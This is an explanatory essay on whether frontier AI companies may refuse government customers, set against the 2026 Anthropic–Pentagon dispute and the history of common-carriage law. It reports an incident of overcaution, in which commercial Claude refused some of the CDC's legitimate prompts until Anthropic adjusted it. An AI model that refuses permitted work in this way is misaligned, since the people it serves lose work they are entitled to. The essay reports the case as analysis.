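# Common carriage and whether frontier AI providers may refuse government customers

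## What does it mean for an AI company to refuse a government customer?

Frontier model providers develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. Their customers include governments, which use the models for work such as intelligence analysis, cyber operations and military planning. Providers commonly sell under a usage policy, a set of contract terms stating what customers may not do with a model. A conflict arises when an agency wants to use a model for a lawful purpose that the policy prohibits, and the provider will not change the policy. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the US Department of Defense (commonly known as the Pentagon, and also calling itself the Department of War since September 2025) use Claude for every lawful purpose.

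Railroads and telephone companies faced a version of this question long before AI companies did. A common carrier is a business that offers to carry goods, people or messages for the public and must serve all comers on reasonable terms. A railroad with that status ordinarily cannot refuse a shipper's lawful freight because its managers dislike what the shipper plans to do with it. Whether an AI company is also a common carrier is a separate and harder question, but the comparison arises because both cases concern whether a private supplier may judge its customers' lawful purposes.

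The common-carriage comparison appeals partly because of how ordinary software is sold. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use*, pointed out that an agency with Microsoft Office can list weapons in Excel as freely as pencils, and that people in government contracting generally disapprove of suppliers choosing which uses to allow. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) instead emphasises that restrictions on where, by whom and in which industries a technology may be used are extremely common, and that a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. But the best AI models are hard to replace. Officials told Albergotti that for some contractors Claude was the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, an official arguing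 for a break with Anthropic conceded that rival models were "just behind" in specialised government applications.

### Four kinds of refusal

A company can refuse a government in at least four ways, and they do not all provoke the same objection.

The plainest form of refusal is declining to sell at all. Anthropic has done this to some private customers. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party. Some of the Pentagon's supporters accept a flat refusal. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business", but objected to a supplier that takes the business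 and then reserves control over lawful military uses. This position fits poorly with common carriage, because a duty to serve, meaning a legal obligation to accept any customer who makes a lawful request and pays the set price, would forbid the refusal that Thayer allows.

In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) told a federal court that it had never offered any customer a model without a usage policy. Its usage limits caused friction with the government before the Pentagon dispute. In September 2025 Albergotti reported that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies, because the tasks included surveillance of US citizens. The policy limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could do with Claude. One official called this a moral judgment about how those agencies do their jobs. Officials also complained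 that the policy was vague. It did not define "domestic surveillance" for law enforcement, whereas OpenAI prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals" and so left room for monitoring with legal authority. Customers find it much harder to plan around a limit that the supplier interprets as cases come up than around one they can read in advance.

A company can also refuse through its model, which may decline requests without anyone at the company reviewing them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the general commercial version of Claude in 2025 instead of the Claude Gov models that Anthropic built for national security customers, and the model refused some of its prompts. After learning of the problem,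 Anthropic worked with the government and partner firms to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Government lawyers repeatedly cited the incident in their case against Anthropic, but the court found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence, or that it was unhappy with the fix. Still, this kind of refusal can affect a customer whose purpose the company doesn't object to, and the customer discovers it only when a prompt fails.

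Militaries have most reason to fear a refusal that comes later, when a provider withdraws service after people have built their work around the model. Anthropic never threatened to do this. Amodei promised a smooth handover to another provider if the Pentagon wanted one, and said the models would stay available on Anthropic's proposed terms for as long as the handover took. Pentagon officials still argued that the company might switch Claude off, or change its behaviour, during an operation. Whether a provider could do this depends on how it delivers the model and where it has placed its limits.

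### The three layers of restriction

The district court's order of 27 August 2026 contains the clearest public account of where those limits are. Commercial Claude has three layers of protection.

Anthropic limits how customers can use Claude in three ways. It trains the model with what developers call alignment techniques, which make it follow human values and intentions more reliably, and a model trained this way may decline a request wherever it runs. Further safeguards around the model detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful as it happens, and sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy that rules out applications "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". The policy relies on customers keeping their promise, whereas training and safeguards act on the model or its output.

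Claude Gov differs from commercial Claude at every layer. The training details below come from Anthropic's brief and the rest from the court's findings.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Training | May refuse to work with classified material | Anthropic trains it to handle classified material |
| Safeguards around the model | Detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene | Record risk scores for prompts, but cannot intervene; Anthropic cannot see the scores |
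| Usage policy | The general list of restrictions | A shorter list, which has always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans |

The court described the usage policy for Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model, because the company's role in deployment ends once it hands the finished Claude Gov model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The model does not change or degrade by itself, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. Anthropic also cannot send out a patch, as a maker of conventional software would. It has to train a new model to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test the replacement before anyone may use it in operations.

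Most of this evidence came from sworn declarations by Anthropic's own staff, which would normally be a reason for caution. But the government offered nothing to rebut it, and by the summer of 2026 its lawyers had stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. On these facts, Anthropic could withdraw service from the Pentagon by ending a contract or declining to supply the next model, but it could not turn off the copy already in use.

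A contract term matters to an agency that means to keep its contracts, even if the other side cannot enforce it. Anthropic could not enforce its terms with the Pentagon, since it probably would not have known if an analyst there had used Claude for a forbidden purpose. Both sides still fought hard over the terms, and the Pentagon spent months trying to get rid of them.

The government also objected to how Anthropic trains its models. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, publicly described Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic builds into its models, as a corporate plot. In court, the government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might quietly alter a future model before delivery to reflect its own moral and policy judgments. The district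 court answered that the Pentagon tests each model and decides when to deploy it, and that the same suspicion could apply to many other suppliers of defence software. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic was especially dangerous, but it does less to address the general worry about what training puts into a model. A buyer can read a usage policy line by line, but it can learn the effects of training only by testing the model, and only for the situations it thinks to test.

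### The negotiation up to 26 February 2026

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, at first through a partnership with the software firm Palantir, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to develop AI capabilities for it. OpenAI, Google and xAI received awards at the same time, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Anthropic's usage policy already banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the district court found no sign that the Pentagon had regarded these bans as a security risk. The Pentagon's own counterintelligence agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

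The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted to replace all usage restrictions with an any-lawful-use term, a clause letting the government use a model for any lawful purpose, whatever the provider's usage policy says. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work already allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, and in the talks the company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions.

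Anthropic kept two restrictions, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on mass surveillance of Americans. The first covered the use of weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved, which Anthropic did not think Claude could do reliably. The second covered, among other things, using AI to assemble scattered records of people's movements, web browsing and associations into a picture of each person's life. Anthropic thought existing law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI made possible.

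Michael and Amodei traded emails and draft contract language from early December until 4 March. On 15 January, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had based the proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and did not mean to second-guess the Pentagon's operational expertise. Michael disagreed, partly because of a 4 December meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the usage policy. In its earlier *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, from March 2026, it noted that the company had proposed contract language disclaiming such authority.

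Michael's objection still has some force. Anthropic presumably offered exceptions to be flexible, but a supplier that grants exceptions to a fixed rule by telephone has to judge individual cases, possibly at a very bad moment. A rule with no exceptions would have kept Anthropic out of operational decisions but restricted the Pentagon more.

Meanwhile Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, had made the demand general policy in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, which ordered that "any lawful use" language go into every Pentagon contract for AI services. In February an official told Axios that there was a large grey area around both limits, and that the Pentagon could not work with a supplier if it had to negotiate individual uses or if Claude might unexpectedly block some of them. The same official said that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, in a way that implied disapproval, whether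 the military had used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners outside routine technical conversations.

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but added that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from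 its systems.

Amodei refused in public on 26 February, a day before the deadline. He acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions and that it was free to choose another supplier, but said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. The Pentagon had asked Anthropic to give up two contract terms, which Amodei called "safeguards", though that word could suggest a mechanism inside the model. Anthropic offered to keep selling with those terms in place. The government began imposing penalties on 27 February. In the resulting litigation, one court ruled for Anthropic and another for the Pentagon, and the dispute was still open in November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

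## Where does the duty to serve everyone come from?

English judges imposed special duties on ferrymen, innkeepers and carriers centuries before railroads existed. Courts and legislatures later extended versions of those duties to dock warehouses, grain stores, waterworks, telegraphs and telephones, and gave different reasons for doing so. Lawyers still disagree about which reason is right. The answer matters for any new industry because each reason applies to a different set of businesses.

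### The common callings

In 1348 a ferryman on the River Humber overloaded his boat with horses, and a customer's mare died. The royal courts would enforce a promise like the ferryman's only if the parties had put it in a sealed document, and they compensated people for wrongs only if the wrongdoer had used force. The customer seemed to meet neither condition, but the King's Bench held the ferryman liable by treating the overloading as a wrong. Ray explains in *Off the Rails* (2024) that the decision opened the royal courts to claims against people who took on a task and did it badly.

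At first, a customer who sued usually had to prove that the defendant had made a specific promise. Courts dropped that requirement for people in a "common calling", such as innkeepers, carriers, tailors and surgeons, who offered their trade to anyone. The offer counted as a promise to do the work properly. Lawyers now use the term "holding out" for offering a service to the public without choosing customer by customer.

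The duty to accept customers is separate from the duty to serve them carefully. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone applied the duty to accept customers to innkeepers and others who sold food and drink to travellers. He wrote that anyone who hung out a sign had made "an implied engagement to entertain all persons who travel that way". An English court had already held a carrier liable in 1694 for refusing to carry goods, comparing the carrier to an innkeeper who turns away a guest. Scholars disagree about whether tailors and surgeons ever owed the same duty, but by the nineteenth century only innkeepers and carriers did.

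Judges defended the innkeeper's duty by pointing to the danger of leaving travellers stranded. In *Rex v. Ivens* (1835), an innkeeper refused a man who arrived after midnight on a Sunday. Judge Coleridge thought a late hour was exactly when a traveller most needed an inn.

The reason for the carrier's duty is less clear. Courts made carriers pay for lost goods even when they were not at fault, because a dishonest carrier could steal a cargo and blame robbers, and the owner would struggle to prove otherwise. That explains the liability, but not why carriers had to accept the goods in the first place. Ray found no case that gives a reason. One scholar theorizes that the English aristocracy depended on safe transport and did not want to leave it to carriers' commercial judgment. Ray also suggests that judges may simply have become used to grouping carriers with innkeepers and given them the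 same duties.

The rule that prices must be reasonable may be even older. Cherry (2001), in *Crisis of Public Utility Deregulation And the Unrecognized Welfare State*, traces it to the medieval doctrine of the "just price", which protected people whose circumstances gave them no bargaining power. On that account, both the price rule and the innkeeper's duty began as protection for people who could not go elsewhere.

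### Wharves, docks and waterworks

Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English chief justice, gave monopoly as a reason for the duty. He wrote that the owner of a private wharf could charge whatever customers would agree to pay. But if the wharf was the only one in the port, or the only one the crown had licensed, everyone landing goods had to use it, so the charges had to be "reasonable and moderate". Hale described such a wharf as "affected with a public interest", a phrase that the U.S. Supreme Court took up two centuries later in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877).

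An English court applied Hale's idea in *Allnutt v. Inglis* (1810). Only the London Dock Company had permission to store imported wine in the port before the importers paid import tax on it. The company claimed it could set any price it liked. Lord Ellenborough agreed that owners normally can, but held that a company enjoying a monopoly must "perform the duty attached to it on reasonable terms". The duty would last only as long as the monopoly, so the company might be free to charge what it liked again if the crown licensed other warehouses.

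American courts reached a similar result for businesses that had received a franchise, a privilege that only government can grant. The usual one was eminent domain, the power to take private land for public use. When New York let a railroad take land, the owners objected that the statute did not oblige the railroad to serve anybody. The court answered in 1831 that the statute did not need to, because a railroad that refused a passenger without a reasonable excuse would be liable anyway. In 1891, an Oregon court similarly held that because a water company had laid its pipes under the public streets, it had to supply every property along them. Such businesses became known as public utilities. They supply an essential service, and the state regulates their prices and their choice of customers.

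### Chicago's grain elevators

*Munn v. Illinois* concerned a business with no franchise. By the 1870s grain from seven or eight western states passed through Chicago's elevators, large warehouses that transferred it from railway cars to ships. Nine firms controlled the city's fourteen elevators, and each January they published the prices they had agreed on. Illinois capped the storage charge at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days. Munn & Scott charged more and did not take out a licence, and a Chicago court fined the firm $100.

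Munn & Scott argued that Illinois had deprived it of property without due process of law. Chief Justice Waite, writing for the majority, disagreed. He wrote that the elevator owners stood in the "gateway of commerce" and took a toll from everyone who passed, so they might have a "virtual" monopoly. He also stated a much wider rule, that property becomes subject to public control when its use is "of public consequence" and affects the community at large. The firm was subject to this control even though it had built its elevator with its own money years before the law. An owner who disliked the control could end it by giving up that use of the property. Waite added that people who feared legislatures would abuse the power should "resort to the polls, not to the courts".

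Justice Field dissented. He read *Allnutt* to mean that a business became public only when government had given it some privilege, and Illinois had given the elevators none. The U.S. Supreme Court nonetheless followed *Munn* in *Budd v. New York* (1892), upholding New York's cap on elevator charges. Judges disagreed about what *Munn* had decided. According to the encyclopedia entry *Affected With a Public Interest*, Justice Bradley explained the case soon after *Munn* as one about monopoly. State courts in Nebraska, Indiana and Maryland instead used the wider rule in the 1880s to impose public duties on telephone companies.

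*Allnutt* and *Munn* were disputes about price. The dock company was willing to take the wine, and the elevators were willing to take the grain. Limits on price and a duty to serve are connected, since a price cap does little for a customer the owner can turn away, and a high enough price amounts to a refusal. Still, the two cases are weaker authority for a duty to serve than their fame suggests.

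### From railroads to telephones

Congress put versions of these duties into federal law with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which covered common carriers that moved passengers or goods between states by rail, or partly by rail and partly by water. The Act mainly targeted discrimination, such as charging one shipper more than another for the same service. *Uncommon Carriage* (Reid, 2024) notes the Act's general wording, which banned unreasonable charges and any "undue or unreasonable preference" without saying what was undue. In 1892 the Supreme Court confirmed that railroads could still treat customers differently for good reason, such as by offering wholesale rates or discounts for distance.

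Railroads were an easy case, because they offered to carry for everyone and had used eminent domain to build their lines. Telegraph companies were a harder case, because they also needed public land for their wires but carried no goods. In 1859 a Californian creditor sued over a telegram that arrived 23 hours late, after other creditors had claimed all of a bankrupt firm's assets. The state's supreme court saw no legal difference between sending a message along a wire and a package along a road. But in 1866, after a garbled telegram turned an order for $700 of gold into one for $7,000, a New York court thought it nearly absurd to treat a company that transmitted ideas like one that hauled merchandise.

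The Supreme Court held in *Primrose v. Western Union* (1894) that a telegraph company had a common carrier's duty to serve all customers alike, but not its duty to insure what it carried, because messages, unlike goods, cannot be embezzled. In 1910 the Mann-Elkins Act brought interstate telegraph and telephone companies under the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 as common carriers.

Meanwhile courts were using Hale's phrase to decide which businesses a legislature could regulate at all. In 1923 the Supreme Court listed three kinds that qualified:

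- businesses holding a public privilege, such as railroads and utilities;
- a few trades with a very long history of regulation, such as inns and gristmills;
- businesses that had "risen to be" public over time.

The Court abandoned this sorting in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), when it upheld state control of milk prices. It held that there is "no closed class or category of businesses affected with a public interest", and that "affected with a public interest" meant only that a state had the power to regulate the business. Ray concludes that *Munn*'s test can no longer identify common carriers. Cherry disputes the common view that *Nebbia* made the older categories irrelevant. Whether they still matter depends largely on who imposes the duty. A legislature that wants to control prices no longer has to show that a business belongs to a special category, such as wharves, but a court with no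 statute to apply still needs a way to tell common carriers from other businesses.

In 1934 Congress passed the Communications Act, which moved telephone and telegraph regulation to a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The Act kept the ban on unreasonable discrimination and excluded radio broadcasters from common carrier status.

### What a common carrier owes

By then the status could involve four duties, though not every business owed all of them.

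| Duty | What it requires | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Service to all | Accept anyone who asks for the usual service and offers to pay, with recognised exceptions | Carriers, innkeepers and franchise holders |
| Reasonable prices | Charge no more than a court, legislature or regulator considers reasonable | Carriers, innkeepers and franchise holders |
| No unjust discrimination | Give similar customers similar terms, unless there is a good reason for the difference | Carriers, innkeepers and franchise holders |
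| Special liability for loss | Pay for lost or damaged goods even without fault | Carriers of physical goods, and innkeepers; telegraph companies were liable only for negligence |

The ban on unjust discrimination still lets carriers treat customers differently in some cases. Reid explains that in telecommunications, courts and the FCC ask whether two customers received a similar service, whether the terms differed, and whether the carrier can justify the difference. Legislatures have also written some preferences into law. An 1848 New York law made telegraph companies send messages in the order they received them, but let newspapers send news of general interest ahead of other messages.

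### The *NARUC* test

The Communications Act defines a common carrier circularly, as "any person engaged as a common carrier for hire", which leaves unclear who owes these duties. Judge Wilkey of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., drew on the common law to give an influential answer in *National Ass'n of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission* (1976), known as *NARUC*.

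The FCC had set aside radio frequencies for a new kind of business selling mobile radio services, mainly for dispatching vehicles, to other organisations. It hoped competition would speed up the technology's development, so it classified these operators as private and exempted them from common carrier rules. State regulators objected. For Wilkey, the essential question was whether a business "undertakes to carry for all people indifferently". A common carrier can offer a service so specialised that few people want it, and it can turn customers away when it is full. But a business that normally decides case by case whether to serve a customer, and on what terms, is not a common carrier. A business that serves everyone indifferently in practice can be a common carrier even if no law requires it to do so. The court let the FCC's classification stand.

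Wilkey added the other half of the test the same year, in a second *NARUC* case about two-way services on leased cable television channels. It requires that customers choose what they send. A telephone company meets this condition because callers decide what to say, but a radio station that picks its own programmes does not. This fits Congress's decision to exclude broadcasters from common carriage. Wilkey also made clear that a business can charge some users less and still be a common carrier.

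### Four rival triggers

Under *NARUC*, a business becomes a common carrier by holding itself out as serving everyone. The great advantage of this test is that a court can observe how a business deals with customers without measuring its power or importance. Reid objects that, on a strict reading, a company can escape the duty by starting to choose its customers, because it then no longer holds itself out as serving everyone. The duty would apply only to companies that already comply, and would disappear just when a customer needs it. Reid accepts that some businesses would find this escape impractical because their customers expect open access.

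A 1901 South Carolina telephone case shows the weakness of a pure holding-out test. The company had made a customer promise to use no other telephone service, and it denied him service after he broke the promise. Under that test, the company could have argued that it had never offered service on any other terms. The court ordered it to serve him anyway, because it had put its poles and wires in the city's streets.

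Monopoly explains that kind of case better, and it explains *Allnutt* and much of *Munn*. Customers with nowhere else to go need protection in a way that other customers don't. But under the law, monopoly is neither necessary nor sufficient for a duty to serve. Innkeepers owed the duty even on roads with several inns. Congress put trucking companies under similar regulation in 1935 although they competed with one another. Reid lists industries with very few sellers, including eyeglasses and office supplies, that nobody treats as common carriers. Monopoly may be the best reason for a legislature to create a duty to serve, but it doesn't reliably identify who already has one.

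Field's theory, that a business owes the duty in return for a public privilege, works well for railroads and waterworks. It also seems fair, since a company that has used the state's power to take its neighbours' land has little reason to object to serving them. But the theory cannot explain the innkeeper in *Rex v. Ivens*, who had received nothing from the state beyond what any business gets, or the elevators in *Munn*. Ray deals with the innkeeper by giving holding out a separate role, and with *Munn* by arguing that the Court got it wrong. Rejecting *Munn* is a serious drawback, given how many courts relied on it for decades.

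The last possible source of the duty, the necessity of the service, does not fully explain which businesses have it. Necessity is the idea behind *Munn*'s wider rule, and probably what most people have in mind when they say a company has become too important to choose its customers. But few services are more necessary than surgery, and the common law dropped whatever duty surgeons once had while keeping ferrymen's. Milk was important enough for New York to control its price, but *Nebbia* did not turn grocers into common carriers. Justice Clarence Thomas, who is sympathetic to wider use of common carrier law, conceded in 2021 that "most things can be described as 'of public interest'".

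### Is there one doctrine at all?

Reid concludes from this untidiness that common carriage is not a coherent field. Reid argues that people who invoke it conflate three questions: which businesses are common carriers, what rules those businesses must follow, and how far the constitutional protection of speech limits the rules. None of these questions has a single historical answer. Congress named the industries it wanted to cover one at a time, and the rules varied with the technology. Courts even disagreed about whether a telegraph company had to transmit a message it knew to be defamatory. Calling a business a common carrier therefore does little more than announce an intention to regulate it.

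Other scholars find the history more coherent. Reid cites Ganesh Sitaraman, who has tried to combine common carriage, public utility law and related rules into one historical framework for when a business may exclude users. Ray's defence is narrower and easier to test. Ray identifies two kinds of common carrier in the law before 1868, when the Fourteenth Amendment took effect. One offered to carry goods or passengers for everyone, and the other had accepted a public franchise. Railroads were both kinds, but telegraph companies were only the second, so judges could deny that a telegraph company was a common carrier and still require it to serve everyone.

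The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they rest largely on different evidence. Reid studies telecommunications after the Civil War, which was mostly governed by statute, while Ray focuses mainly on earlier common law. Ray's reason is constitutional. If common carriers have weaker speech rights than other businesses, a legislature should not be able to take away a business's rights just by changing the definition of a common carrier. Ray explains the older cases well, except for *Munn*, but Reid is more convincing about what happened once Congress took over.

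Ray and Reid would also both reject the argument that a provider must accept every customer because its service is important. Ray would ask whether the company carries goods or passengers for all comers, or has accepted a privilege from the state. Reid would ask what problem the legislature is trying to solve, and whether a duty to serve would solve it.

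## On what grounds could a common carrier turn a customer away?

A common carrier could refuse a customer for a good reason, and much of the litigation was about which reasons were good. Justice Joseph Story gave an early and much-cited answer in *Jencks v. Coleman* (1835), a case in the Circuit Court for the District of Rhode Island.

Samuel Jencks was an agent for a stagecoach line between Providence and Boston. He regularly rode the steamboats that served Providence and recruited their passengers for his employer's coaches. The steamboat owners had a contract with a rival coach company, so they banned him, and the captain of the *Benjamin Franklin* refused to take him to Newport even though he offered the usual fare. Jencks's lawyers, who included Daniel Webster, argued that the owners were supporting a monopoly and had no right to ask why he was travelling.

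Story told the jury that the captain had to carry Jencks if the boat had room and there was "no reasonable objection" to his character or conduct. But the owners could exclude anyone who ignored the boat's reasonable rules, caused disturbances or had a suspicious character, and they could inquire into passengers' motives. They could refuse a suspected thief, for example, and a ferryman could refuse a man crossing the river to trespass on the ferryman's land. Story went further and let a carrier refuse someone who meant to harm its business. The jury found for the captain.

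At least one later federal court disapproved of the decision, and protecting a carrier's profits is the hardest of Story's grounds to defend. The more widely accepted grounds were lack of room, failure to pay, an unlawful purpose, danger to others, and a request for a service the carrier had never offered to the public.

### Room, payment and danger

Refusals for lack of room or payment raised few questions of principle. People who sued carriers usually stressed that they had offered the fare, as Jencks did. Refusals based on danger were harder to judge, because the carrier had to predict what would happen. The Supreme Court's *Pearson v. Duane* (1866) concerned a man whom revolutionary authorities had expelled from a town, threatening to kill him if he came back. A ship's captain could refuse before sailing to take such a passenger there, for fear of causing more trouble, but once the ship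 had sailed he could not turn away someone who had offered the fare and behaved properly.

A test of reasonableness also depends on who applies it. In 1879 Judge Erskine heard a claim from a steamboat passenger whom an officer had sent to a lower cabin for "colored people". She refused to go, offered the usual fare, and left the boat after the crew threatened to put her off at the next landing. Erskine held that she had no claim because the lower cabin was substantially as good. A carrier's freedom to make rules for its passengers could thus protect racial segregation.

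### Unlawful purposes

Justice Story let a captain act on suspicion. In 1961, Congress instead gave law enforcement a role in cutting off illegal gambling over telephone and telegraph lines. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1084(d) (2011), a federal, state or local law enforcement agency can notify a carrier in writing that someone is using a line, or will use it, to send or receive gambling information illegally. The carrier must then cut off the line after giving the customer reasonable notice. The carrier is not liable for complying, and the customer can ask a court or regulator to keep or restore the service.

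Under this rule, the carrier doesn't judge lawfulness itself, so it doesn't have to investigate its customers or guess at their motives. But a customer can lose service before a judge has looked at the evidence. The rule also covers only purposes that are already illegal, so a carrier can't use it to refuse a customer whose plans are lawful but alarming.

### Services the carrier never offered

Express companies carried money, valuables and urgent parcels in the baggage cars of passenger trains, with their own messengers on board to guard them. In 1880 three railroads ended these arrangements, and at least two of them planned to handle express parcels themselves. The express companies sued to keep their space on the trains.

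Chief Justice Waite, who had written the *Munn* opinion nine years earlier, ruled for the railroads in the Supreme Court's *Express Cases* (1886). The railroads were common carriers, and the two that wanted the express business for themselves were still willing to take the express companies' parcels on ordinary terms. But no railroad had ever offered itself to the public as "a common carrier of common carriers". Each express company had negotiated a contract for reserved space on passenger trains, which did not have enough room to offer this to everyone. The companies had invested millions of dollars expecting to keep that space, and Waite accepted that their service had become a public necessity. Neither the investment nor the public's need gave them a right to stay, because the public could still send parcels. A few states required railroads to give all express companies equal facilities,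 but no such law applied to these railroads.

A customer could therefore insist on ordinary service but not on a special arrangement, even one it had received for years. Railroads later tried and failed to use a similar distinction to avoid carrying nuclear material on ordinary terms.

### Spent nuclear fuel

Eastern railroads carried spent nuclear fuel, the radioactive material removed from a reactor after use, through the 1960s and into the 1970s. They carried it under private contracts instead of including it in their tariffs, the published prices and terms open to any shipper. A typical contract let the railroad end the service at will, limited its liability for accidents, and required a special train of fewer than five cars moving slowly along chosen routes.

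In 1976 the federal Energy Research and Development Administration and some eastern utilities complained to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroad rates. The Commission ordered the railroads to publish reasonable rates for spent nuclear fuel and for waste that was less radioactive, such as contaminated work clothes. Twenty-two railroads challenged the order, and the Sixth Circuit ruled against them in *The Akron, Canton & Youngstown Railroad Company v. the Interstate Commerce Commission* (1979).

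The railroads argued that they were common carriers in general but private carriers of nuclear material, because they had never held themselves out as carrying it for the public. Judge Peck answered that holding out might have mattered at common law, but Congress had since made railroads common carriers by statute. A railroad could not escape that status by calling itself private in its contracts. Reid's worry that a company can shed the duty by starting to choose its customers therefore applies much less where Congress has made an industry's companies common carriers by statute.

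Peck still allowed genuine special engagements. A railroad could make a one-off contract to move a circus or to carry precious metals for the government. It did not have to start carrying silver and gold tableware if it had never done so and a more suitable carrier was available. Nuclear material was different because the railroads had carried it for years and the country would continue to need them to. The Commission had also found that trucks would make more trips, which would expose more people to radiation and raise the chance of an accident.

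The government had no special status in this reasoning. The federal agency had complained as a shipper alongside the utilities, and Peck based the railroads' duty on the needs of the public at large.

The railroads also argued that their own "lamentably poor" safety records made them unfit to carry the fuel on ordinary terms. Peck thought they had taken part of this argument to the wrong agency, because the Department of Transportation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already had safety rules for nuclear cargo. The Sixth Circuit adopted the Interstate Commerce Commission's (ICC) formula and held that a carrier "cannot refuse to haul any materials which meet" those rules. A carrier could, however, ask the ICC to approve a stricter practice if it could show that the practice was reasonable.

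Peck added in a footnote that none of the railroads had taken the opportunity to comment on the two agencies' rules. This seems to have been out of date by the time of the decision. Conrail, one of the railroads in the case, had urged the NRC four months earlier, in August 1979, to require special handling for each shipment of spent fuel.

### The fight over special trains

The railroads then published rates, but based them on special trains. These trains carried only nuclear cargo, with buffer cars on either side of the fuel and staff on board to watch it, and never went above 35 miles an hour. When a special train met another train, one of the two had to stop. The Commission struck down these rates in May 1980, and the D.C. Circuit also ruled against the railroads in *Consolidated Rail Corporation v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1981). By then the federal government was the only customer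 shipping spent fuel in significant amounts, although the Commission expected utilities to start soon because their storage was filling up.

The railroads feared that the casks, the heavily shielded containers that held the fuel, could leak after a fast collision or in a long fire. Sabotage was another danger. A consumer campaigner had told Congress that a successful attack on a cask in a city could cause at least 1,600 early deaths and 11,000 later deaths from cancer. Resources' *New Perspectives on Transporting Nuclear Wastes in Dedicated Trains* explains that even an accident that released no radioactive material could also close a line for a long time, and that it was unclear whether the federal nuclear indemnity scheme would cover the railroads' lost business.

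The Commission relied on its own environmental study, which compared accidents on regular and special trains. Under assumptions the study described as realistic, radiation from accidents would cause one cancer death every 1,660 years with regular trains and one every 6,250 years with special trains. Under worst-case assumptions, the figures were one every six months and one every five years. But the study also estimated that special trains would cause about 1.6 deaths a year in ordinary railway accidents. Those deaths would far outnumber the cancer deaths prevented under the realistic assumptions, and would offset most of them under the worst-case ones.

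The evidence on cost was weaker. Judge Wald, writing for the D.C. Circuit, stated that special trains made transport many times more expensive, but conceded that the record contained no hard evidence directly comparing costs with and without them. A General Electric manager had estimated that special trains would increase costs by two or three times.

Much of the case was about who should judge safety. The railroads wanted the Commission to accept any rational decision they made. The shippers wanted it to ignore the railroads' safety evidence because the two safety agencies had exclusive authority. Wald took a middle position, under which a railroad could charge for an extra safety measure if the benefit was in proportion to the cost and the measure was an economical way to achieve that benefit. But when expert agencies had written comprehensive rules for the danger, the Commission should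 presume that expensive measures beyond those rules were unnecessary. The railroad could try to prove otherwise, and Wald gave four examples of how.

| What a railroad might prove | What the court found |
|---|---|
| The agencies expected others to add substantially to their rules | The rules were comprehensive, and nothing suggested that the agencies saw them as bare minimums |
| The agencies did not know about special trains | The railroads had proposed special trains to the NRC, which rejected them in June 1980 |
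| The railroads had no real chance to make their case to the agencies | They could petition both agencies to change the rules |
| Unusual conditions on a railroad's own routes justified special trains | The eastern railroads offered no evidence that their routes were different |

The court found enough evidence for the Commission's conclusion without Wald's presumption, on which the Commission had not explicitly relied. The ruling still let railroads take any extra precautions they could afford at the permitted rate, which the Commission had set slightly higher than usual for that purpose. But railroads could not make customers buy a far more expensive service to have their cargo carried at all.

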